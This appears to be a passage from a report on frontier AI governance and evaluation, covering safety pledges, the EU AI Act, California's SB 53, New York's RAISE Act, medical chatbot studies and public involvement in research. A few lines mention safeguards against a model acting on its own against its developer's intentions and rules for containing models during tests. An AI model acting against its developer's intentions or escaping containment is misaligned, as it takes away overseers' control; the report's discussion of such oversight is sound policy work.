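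Two more pledges followed within ten weeks. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. In December, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported that Google had joined Anthropic, OpenAI and others in agreeing to ten principles drafted by a British foundation. With so many overlapping pledges, a company can sign the ones that suit it and still appear committed to safety.

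### Laws in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of the most advanced models, normally those that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. These developers must evaluate their models, test them with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Following the code of practice is one way to comply. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

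California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

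New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

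A company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns $1 million in under 11 minutes, while the EU's maximum fine would cost it 11 days' revenue. A large developer might therefore treat the American fines as a minor expense, though it would probably care more about bad publicity.

| | What the company must do | How precise | Who checks | Who may see the result | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
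| White House, 2023 | Keep eight promises on testing, security and openness | Vague | Nobody | The public, for one promise | No penalty |
| White House accord, 2026 | Set up four layers of control | Vague; the company chooses its controls | Its own team, an auditor it hires and a board committee | The board committee | No penalty |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Allow outside tests and share incident alerts | Vague | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Recipients of alerts | No penalty |
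| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report incidents | General, with detail in the code | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents | Precise on paperwork, not on safety levels | The state's attorney general | The public sees frameworks; the state sees incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
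| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | A new state office and the attorney general | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Writing the rule one has to follow

SB 53 requires a company to follow its previously voluntary framework, but the company still writes the framework. In the earlier example, a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen in 5% of attempts. If a developer promises 100 test attempts in its framework and runs only 90, it has broken its framework, even though its test had a 99% chance of finding the danger. Another developer that promises ten attempts and runs all ten has kept its framework with a test that had a 40% chance of finding the danger.

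A lawyer who noticed this would advise the first company to promise less. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its commitments, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. A weaker safeguard may therefore be in use for a month before the public learns of it.

Vague wording also helps a company accused of breaking its commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it was treating as High risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to prevent such a model from acting on its own against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas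 Project could have made the same complaint without SB 53, but no attorney general could have taken OpenAI to court for departing from its framework. Even so, the dispute was about what OpenAI had meant to promise, and nobody could use the law to challenge that promise as inadequate.

The EU gives its regulator more say. A developer that follows the code also defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, but it must justify these choices to the AI Office, which can find the justification inadequate. The public has no part in this review.

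### What members of the public can do

Under the three voluntary agreements, people outside the companies can read what the companies choose to publish but have no right to comment, complain or sue.

SB 53 gives them a little more, because the state's emergency office must provide a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. This could help if a model attacked an outside company, since the victim would know, but it is less useful for an incident inside a developer's own systems. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so people who say the Hugging Face breach harmed them have had to use other laws. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI that relies on California's computer-crime law.

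New York's new office can make rules, and state agencies there must normally publish a proposed rule and accept public comments before adopting it. This is the clearest opportunity for public participation in either state's law. As in California, private citizens can't sue under the Act.

Anyone in the EU can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act. But those authorities mainly supervise finished AI products, while the AI Office supervises the underlying models. Businesses that build on a model may complain to the AI Office directly, but the Act doesn't give ordinary people that right. A separate EU law, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, should help people who suffer harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation by showing that the product was defective and caused the injury, without proving that the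 maker was careless.

Investors in the United States may have a stronger legal claim than either group. Securities law lets buyers of newly issued shares sue over seriously misleading statements in a prospectus. If Anthropic exaggerated its safety practices in its prospectus, an investor who lost money on the shares would have a clearer right to sue over the exaggeration than someone harmed by its model.

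### Bills before Congress

Congress had several proposals for a federal law but had passed none by early December. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the Great American AI Act, released in June, would require audits of leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Critics, including trade unions and consumer advocates, objected to the freeze.

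In July, House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan were among those who proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties as model cards, risk management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with more duties for larger developers. These would give the public more information but no role in deciding what auditors look for. The sponsors also want one national standard to replace differing state laws. If it replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act, its value would depend on whether the federal duties were stronger than the state ones.

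OpenAI supports the bill. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that the bill would have developers embed outside evaluators in their work. In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that evaluators can't change a company's behaviour by themselves and also need common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a rule that the company must fix what they find.

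Progress has been slow. In August the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act, and he wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

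Senators were discussing a stronger draft bill that would give the government power to block releases, override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on developers (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions, whatever its framework promises. Under the Hand formula, one traditional test in American courts, a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

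Suppose a $2 million safeguard would prevent an attack that kills 1,000 people. American transport regulators value preventing a death at about $13 million, so the loss would be $13 billion. If the yearly chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $13 million a year, and skipping the safeguard would be careless. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only $130,000, and the company could reasonably skip it. Courts would be as uncertain about these probabilities as anyone who tries to set a risk limit.

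A duty of care would take the final judgement away from the company. If injured people could sue under it, a jury would often decide what was reasonable. American courts choose potential jurors at random from the public, so these lawsuits would be an unusually powerful form of lay participation. But they would come only after someone had suffered harm, and a developer might not be able to pay for the damage from a disaster.

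The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That day, while the six companies were signing the White House accord, the Democratic senator Mark Warner tried to pass a separate bill for mandatory safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). This procedure involves no recorded vote, so voters went into the midterm elections without knowing how the other 98 senators would have voted.

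### Ten gaps in British law

Britain has a well-regarded AI Security Institute but no law on frontier AI safety. The institute isn't a regulator and relies on developers to give it access. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps. These gaps are also a useful checklist for assessing the laws that already exist elsewhere.

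| Gap in Britain | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of acceptable harm and risk | Developer proposes; AI Office can object | Defines a catastrophe, but no acceptable probability |
| Legal power to get access to models | Yes | No |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Yes, under the code, with exceptions | Developer discloses whether it used outsiders |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Partly, under the code | Framework must cover internal use |
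| Safety evidence before release | Report to the AI Office | Published report at release |
| Mandatory incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Yes | No |
| Extra safeguards for irreversible release | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Liability and redress | Under separate product law | No new right to sue |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, for some staff |

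"Irreversible release" means publishing a model's weights, since a developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Neither law has a special rule for it, although it removes the regulator's main remedy, withdrawing the model.

The committee suggests combining five approaches to close the gaps: targeted regulation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. A duty to prevent harm would go further than SB 53 because a company could breach it even after fully following its own framework.

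Redress matters particularly for people who never chose to use a system. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. For instance, an employer that buys a tool for monitoring staff may have to compensate a worker for an error that only the developer could have prevented.

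The business committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept. The government would take advice from research, innovation and academic institutions and answer to Parliament. Citizens would therefore take part mainly by voting. They can also submit evidence to the committee, as they could for its report, but ministers are free to reject the committee's recommendations.

### Stale rules, small firms and moving abroad

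Critics of binding rules argue that the rules will soon be out of date. In September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological progress had made a House task force's AI report, then less than two years old, obsolete. Thresholds based on computing power are especially vulnerable. Suppose that each year better methods halve the number of calculations needed to train a model of a given ability. If a model takes 2 × 10^26 calculations to train today, an equally capable one would take 2.5 × 10^25 in three years, well below California's threshold.

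Legislators can plan for rules becoming outdated. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new Act, and can designate a model that falls below it. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them. Other duties, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, will make as much sense in 2030 as they do now. The risk of outdated rules is therefore a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but it is a poor reason not to legislate.

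Another objection is that regulation favours large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act therefore require less of smaller developers. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a very capable model, and SB 53 wouldn't require it to publish a framework, only a shorter report at release and any incident reports.

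Voluntary commitments also affect companies unequally. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all large or well-funded developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Part of the gap may reflect which companies can afford staff to write public documents.

The third worry, that strict rules will drive AI work to other countries, is weaker for the EU because the AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model there, wherever its engineers work. A company can escape the rules only by giving up European customers, which some will do for particular products. In 2024 Meta withheld a new Llama model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, though its complaint was mostly about data protection. European users lost access to the model, but Meta had no need to move its researchers.

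The worry is more serious when a model can harm people in places where it isn't sold. Stricter rules in California would not protect Californians from an attack that used a model developed and released elsewhere. The British committee notes that American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, and that the Chinese models are increasingly available for anyone to download. The committee is now collecting evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety.

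## Testing AI systems in the settings where people use them

The EU's AI Act and many voluntary commitments call for developers to evaluate their models, but most evaluations involve no users. A tester sends the model a set of prompts and scores the answers. Harm also depends on who uses the model, which institution has adopted it and whom its output affects. A chatbot may name the right illness in an exam question, yet fail a patient who forgets to mention a key symptom. A model may also fail a test that makes it choose one of four answers, but pose no danger in practice because it would send the patient to hospital when answering freely. Studies of medical chatbots have found both problems.

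An evaluation in context studies real users, workplaces or communities as well as the model's outputs. It usually takes more time and money than testing the model with a set of prompts, and some dangers are too serious to study this way.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, took the approach from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how people and machines interact instead of checking each component alone.

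The capability layer covers the model and its parts. Evaluators measure how often it makes factual errors, repeats stereotypes or gives dangerous instructions, and whether it performs worse in some languages. At the human interaction layer, they study whether the system works for the people using it, which groups it serves badly, and whether people come to rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment, which may be too small to notice in any one conversation.

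Evaluators can study misinformation, for example, at three layers at once. A capability test counts a model's false statements, and a study of human interaction measures how many readers believe them. At the systemic layer, researchers might examine whether people's trust in the news media changes as such statements spread.

Weidinger and her colleagues also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested capability, while evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Three-quarters dealt with text, only four covered audio, and none covered video. Even popular subjects had large gaps. Of the 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 17% were about gender and occupation, and the bias tests largely ignored age, religion, disability and social class. The collection may have missed some published work, and it couldn't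 include tests that companies kept private.

A more recent audit, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026), reviewed only benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Of the 210 safety benchmarks it covered, 81% tested only for known dangers with predetermined triggers, and just two looked for dangers nobody had foreseen. In 68%, the model answered isolated messages rather than holding a conversation. About 79% relied on pass-or-fail scores, which can count an insult and a recipe for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

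A pass rate also leaves out how often the dangerous situation arises. Suppose two chatbots each mishandle 2% of messages about suicide. The first is a homework helper where 1 in 100,000 messages is about suicide, so it fails once in 5 million messages. The second is a companion app where 1 in 500 messages is about suicide, so it fails once in 25,000 messages. They have the same benchmark score, but the companion app fails 200 times as often. For this reason, Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark results with estimates of real use, though the company that runs a chatbot may be the only one that knows what its users ask.

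### Medical advice as an exam

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it with 60 written cases. They ran each case in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and asked the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 52% of responses to clear emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department immediately.

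That figure comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, all to versions of just four cases. Each case described either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. In a further test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other well-known emergencies, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. A more troubling result came from a case in which a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The chatbot displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses to that case, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results.

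The format of the test may explain much of the 52% figure. The prompt required a single-letter answer and did not allow clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats.

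Free answers didn't always help, though. When the same team ran the 60 original cases on six models, accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompt and 78.7% with patient-style messages and free answers. For the four emergency cases, the share of answers that graders marked as not urgent enough rose from 17% to 50%. In every free answer marked this way, the model had recommended same-day care, which the graders placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Same-day care may be soon enough for some patients, but someone who is struggling to breathe could die waiting for it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region. Their results show that changing the format can move a model from failing every time to passing every time, so evaluators should report results in more than one format.

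### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested medical chatbots with people. The team, based mainly at Oxford University, recruited 1,298 UK adults in groups meant to match the national population.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants read up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought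 relevant. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and then ran the experiment again with GPT-4o playing the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

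People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's would be.

The transcripts help explain where the knowledge got lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users hadn't given them enough information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at choosing between them.

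The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither medical licensing exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. Some models scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either every run was right or every run was wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem outside medicine. It compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback, and more capable models didn't necessarily simulate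 users more realistically.

The experiment has limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it less well. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people can often look up successfully without a chatbot. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024, and developers have since released several generations of better models.

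### Newer models and real patients

Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that alone may not help people much. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested 12 models on 211 mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Three GPT-5 models avoided at least 39% of them, while GPT-4o avoided no more than 15%. However, the Oxford participants did badly with models that could already answer most of the questions correctly.

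Having the chatbot ask the questions could help more. *SymptomAI* (2026) found that chatbots that interviewed people about their symptoms were more accurate than one that left users to decide what to mention. Accuracy did not differ significantly between chatbots that followed a doctor's standard list of questions and those that chose their own. The benefit of interviewing fits the Oxford transcripts, where missing information often caused failures.

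Trials with real patients have had better results, but they measured different things. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,069 people at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took their history and wrote a report for the doctor. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used it on their own, and they found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Patients, carers, doctors and nurses had helped design the chatbot, which may be one reason it worked. The trial mainly measured time and reported experience, so it doesn't show whether anyone's health improved. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings.

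*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on AMIE, a Google system that interviewed patients with urgent concerns at an American primary care clinic. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. This was an early study by the developer, and larger comparisons are needed to confirm the result. In both trials, a doctor saw the patient afterwards. The Oxford participants, like most people who ask a chatbot for advice at home, had no doctor to correct the chatbot or their own misunderstanding of it.

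### Effects on clinics and health services

The Chinese trial also measured some effects at the systemic layer. Doctors who took part saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar doctors who didn't, and waiting times were similar in both groups. A health service might welcome seeing more patients, or might decide that a three-minute consultation is already too short.

Advice that seems merely cautious in one conversation can also strain health services when many people follow it. In the ChatGPT Health test, the chatbot recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by suggesting a doctor's appointment. At that rate, a million people with minor complaints who followed the chatbot's advice would make 650,000 unnecessary visits. The Oxford team found no significant sign that chatbots made people more cautious, but it recommended that health services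 watch for this effect.

A trial in Kenya shows how hard it is to measure an AI tool's effects on health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4o tool that checks clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes. The tool is for clinicians, but it uses technology similar to that of patient chatbots, and the researchers tested it in a working health system. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them 3 and 14 days later. The main outcome was treatment failure, such as unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an emergency admission or a missed diagnosis.

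Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial rules out a large increase in treatment failures but can't establish a benefit.

The clinicians' behaviour may explain part of this. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in about 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions to follow or ignore the advice were unjustified 72% of the time. A capability test would have shown that the advice was mostly good, but not that clinicians often didn't use it.

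### From a government pilot to user panels

Some researchers want to make studies of this kind routine. Reva Schwartz has helped lead three successive efforts. The first was ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched in 2024. Its pilot combined model testing, attack-testing (red-teaming) and field testing, in which people use a system normally. In one task, a chatbot had to discuss television programmes without revealing the plot, with spoilers as a harmless substitute for information that a system has to protect.

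Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, then set out a broader programme for studying AI's longer-term effects on the people and organisations that use it. For a clinic that is considering a symptom chatbot, it would work roughly like this:

1. Evaluators, staff and patients agree on the problem they want to solve, such as long waits, and on what would count as an improvement.
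2. They define the important concepts precisely. "Urgent", for example, might mean that a patient needs care within four hours.
3. They identify the groups most likely to suffer from errors, such as patients who speak little English, and ask what could go wrong for them.
4. Red-teamers look for ways to make the chatbot fail.
5. Field testers find out how often those failures happen in ordinary use.

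The last two steps complement each other. A red-teamer might find that the chatbot misses heart attacks when a patient jokes about the pain, but only a field test can show whether real patients joke about it.

This process is thorough, but each clinic would have to pay for its own study, and the results might be hard to compare. In *Real-World AI Evaluation* (March 2026), Schwartz and Waters proposed a shared alternative called FRAME, based at Virginia State University. Sponsors, such as a group of hospitals, would help write realistic scenarios. Thousands of paid or volunteer panellists would work through them online in a "testing sandbox", a controlled environment that records what they do. Panellists would report where they got confused, what they had to correct and when they gave up, rather than grade the AI's answers.

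A script would run the same scenarios on the AI system without human participants. Human reviewers and a language model would then sort both sets of records into the same categories, so evaluators could see where real use differs from the scripted version. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into regularly published indicators in six areas: who uses a system, how they work with it, which groups it serves badly, early signs of harm, value to organisations, and longer-term effects on culture and society.

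FRAME could make evaluations in context faster and easier to compare, but it is still a plan, and no one has yet shown that its indicators predict what happens in a real workplace. A panellist at home does not face the pressure of waiting patients or a manager. Sponsors would also help choose the scenarios, and a hospital group may be more interested in saving staff time than in patients who give up on the chatbot and go without care.

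### Harms in Africa that safety tests miss

Evaluators can only find harms in the places and languages they study. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that government AI safety institutes, most of them in rich countries, concentrate on what models can do, such as deceive people or assist with biological weapons, while many harms in Africa come from the way institutions use AI. Examples from Orembo, of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, digital identity schemes that people can't refuse, and welfare systems that offer no appeal. She also cites a UN scientific panel's report that machine translation had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

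These harms call for different tests. Language failures are the easiest to find, because native speakers can write test questions and a laboratory anywhere can run them. Exclusion is harder to detect, because a credit model might predict repayment accurately for everyone with a bank record and still shut out a market trader who has always dealt in cash. An evaluator would have to look at who applied, who was refused and who never tried. With surveillance, a better test score may mean a greater risk of harm, since a system that recognises faces more accurately is more useful to a government that wants to track protesters.

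Orembo adds that many safety measures depend on other institutions. A published risk report is useful where journalists can investigate it, regulators can demand changes and courts can order compensation, but it may achieve nothing where they can't. The Kenyan trial is a small example, since the country's medical device regulator decided the AI tool was outside its remit.

Her article makes an argument and doesn't measure how common these harms are, and Africans would also suffer in a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. But separate tests can cover the risks she describes and catastrophic ones. Few bodies are responsible for looking for the first kind. She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, which could pool scarce expertise and work with civil society groups that see problems early. It could study deployed systems without a developer's help, but would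 need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

The Kenyan trial shows that researchers in Africa can already run large, careful studies. But one study per continent isn't enough, because all 16 clinics in the trial belonged to one private urban network with regular audits, and the tool might do more good or more harm in a rural public clinic.

### Matching the method to the risk

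Evaluating AI systems in context can be faster and cheaper than its reputation suggests. The Oxford team collected its data in under eight weeks and paid participants about £3,000 in total, not counting staff time. The journal published the results 16 months later, when the models were out of date, but a developer or regulator could publish much sooner.

Rare harms are a bigger problem. If a chatbot gives fatal advice in one conversation in 10,000, a study of 1,800 conversations has about a 16% chance of including one (1 − 0.9999^1,800). The Kenyan researchers report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths could require more than 100,000 patients, which would take about two and a half years at the rate they enrolled people. An automated test can run 100,000 prompts in a day, and anyone can repeat it exactly, whereas a second group of patients will always differ from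 the first.

Nobody can ethically run a field test of catastrophic misuse, so the closest safe substitute is a trial with less dangerous tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represent reverse genetics, a technique for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Unlike a written quiz, the trial measured whether people could carry out the steps. But a determined group with more time and money might do better than supervised novices, and the trial couldn't show how many people would want to try. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

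| Risk | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Capability tests in secure conditions, then trials with safer tasks | Can't show who would attempt an attack |
| Errors in neglected languages | Test questions by native speakers, then user studies | Someone has to pay for each language |
| Users who misunderstand or over-trust advice | Randomised studies with people | Participants face no real danger |
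| Exclusion from credit or welfare | Audits of real decisions, refusals and appeals | Some people have already lost out |
| Surveillance | Review of the buyer's powers and plans before use | Plans can change after the purchase |
| Rare injuries and pressure on services | Monitoring after release | Slow, and other causes are hard to rule out |

For a medical chatbot, a developer could run capability tests after every update and repeat the user study whenever an update changed how the chatbot questions people. It could then release the product to a few clinics and watch for problems before releasing it more widely. Someone would still have to decide what results are good enough, which is a judgement about acceptable risk. A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them, so it has to find serious problems beforehand.

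## Bringing affected people into evaluation research

A study of real patients or workers can still mislead if researchers ask the wrong question or measure the wrong thing, and people affected by the AI system may notice this before the researchers do. *Who should I involve in my research and why?*, an article for health researchers, distinguishes the general public, who can help decide how to spend public money fairly, from people with experiential knowledge, such as that gained by living through an illness. An evaluation, unlike a citizens' assembly, mainly needs people with relevant experience. A dialysis patient, for example, may spot a flaw that many healthy people would miss.

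Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, argue that affected people's knowledge makes evaluations more accurate. Nathan Matias founded Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that uses statistics to document human rights abuses. They describe five stages at which affected people can improve a study: making sure the question is open, measurement, explanation, inference and interpretation.

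### Open questions and unexpected explanations

Matias and Price call an open question "equipoise", a term from medical trials. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) describes it as a condition in which people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared process and accept the outcome. Suppose a hospital says that an AI alarm for sepsis saves lives, while its nurses say that false alarms take them away from sicker patients. Before a trial, the two sides could agree on what to count and which result would make the hospital switch the alarm off. If managers intend to keep the alarm whatever the result, the nurses have little reason to help with the trial. The public similarly has little reason to help test a model that its developer will release regardless of the results.

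Affected people may want AI to answer different questions from those researchers usually choose. In *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets*, data scientists report that people with several long-term illnesses were particularly interested in forecasting when they would be well, whereas most medical AI predicts disease. But *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a review of cancer care, found that patients mostly took part in early design and seldom in work on the AI itself.

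At the explanation stage, users can help researchers understand why a system behaves as it does. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023) describes an experiment with the volunteer moderators of a large news forum on Reddit. They posted messages encouraging readers to fact-check articles from unreliable sources. The site's ranking algorithm might have treated the extra activity as a sign of popularity and promoted the articles. Instead, across 1,104 discussions, the messages pushed articles down the ranking by as much as 25 places on average. Researchers could not have learned this by testing the algorithm alone, because the ranking depended on what readers did.

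### Recoding police complaints in Chicago

Measurement goes wrong when researchers count what is easy to count. HRDAG gives the example of using healthcare costs to measure health. Costs also fall when patients stop going to the doctor, so a system could seem to improve health while people get sicker.

The Chicago police gave each complaint against an officer one primary category. According to HRDAG's *Scanning Documents to Uncover Police Violence*, a complaint alleging sexual misconduct during an improper search could be filed under "improper search of person", so anyone who searched the records for sexual misconduct would miss it. The Invisible Institute, a local journalism organisation, won access to the files through lawsuits.

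Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface Launches* describes how the organisation and HRDAG then recoded the complaints. The team identified 27,000 complaints from 2011 to 2015. Over five months, more than 200 volunteers met weekly to read what people had written, and labelled more than 4,000 complaints by hand, using categories that included sexual violation, home invasion and neglect. The team used these labels to train a machine-learning model, Judy, to sort the rest.

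HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* reports that the police had often described serious allegations, including rape, as something more routine. Volunteers also noticed that many people had complained that the police failed to respond to missing-person reports. Two researchers followed this up and won a Pulitzer Prize. A later investigation, Invisible Institute's *Pattern of Abuse*, also built on the recoding.

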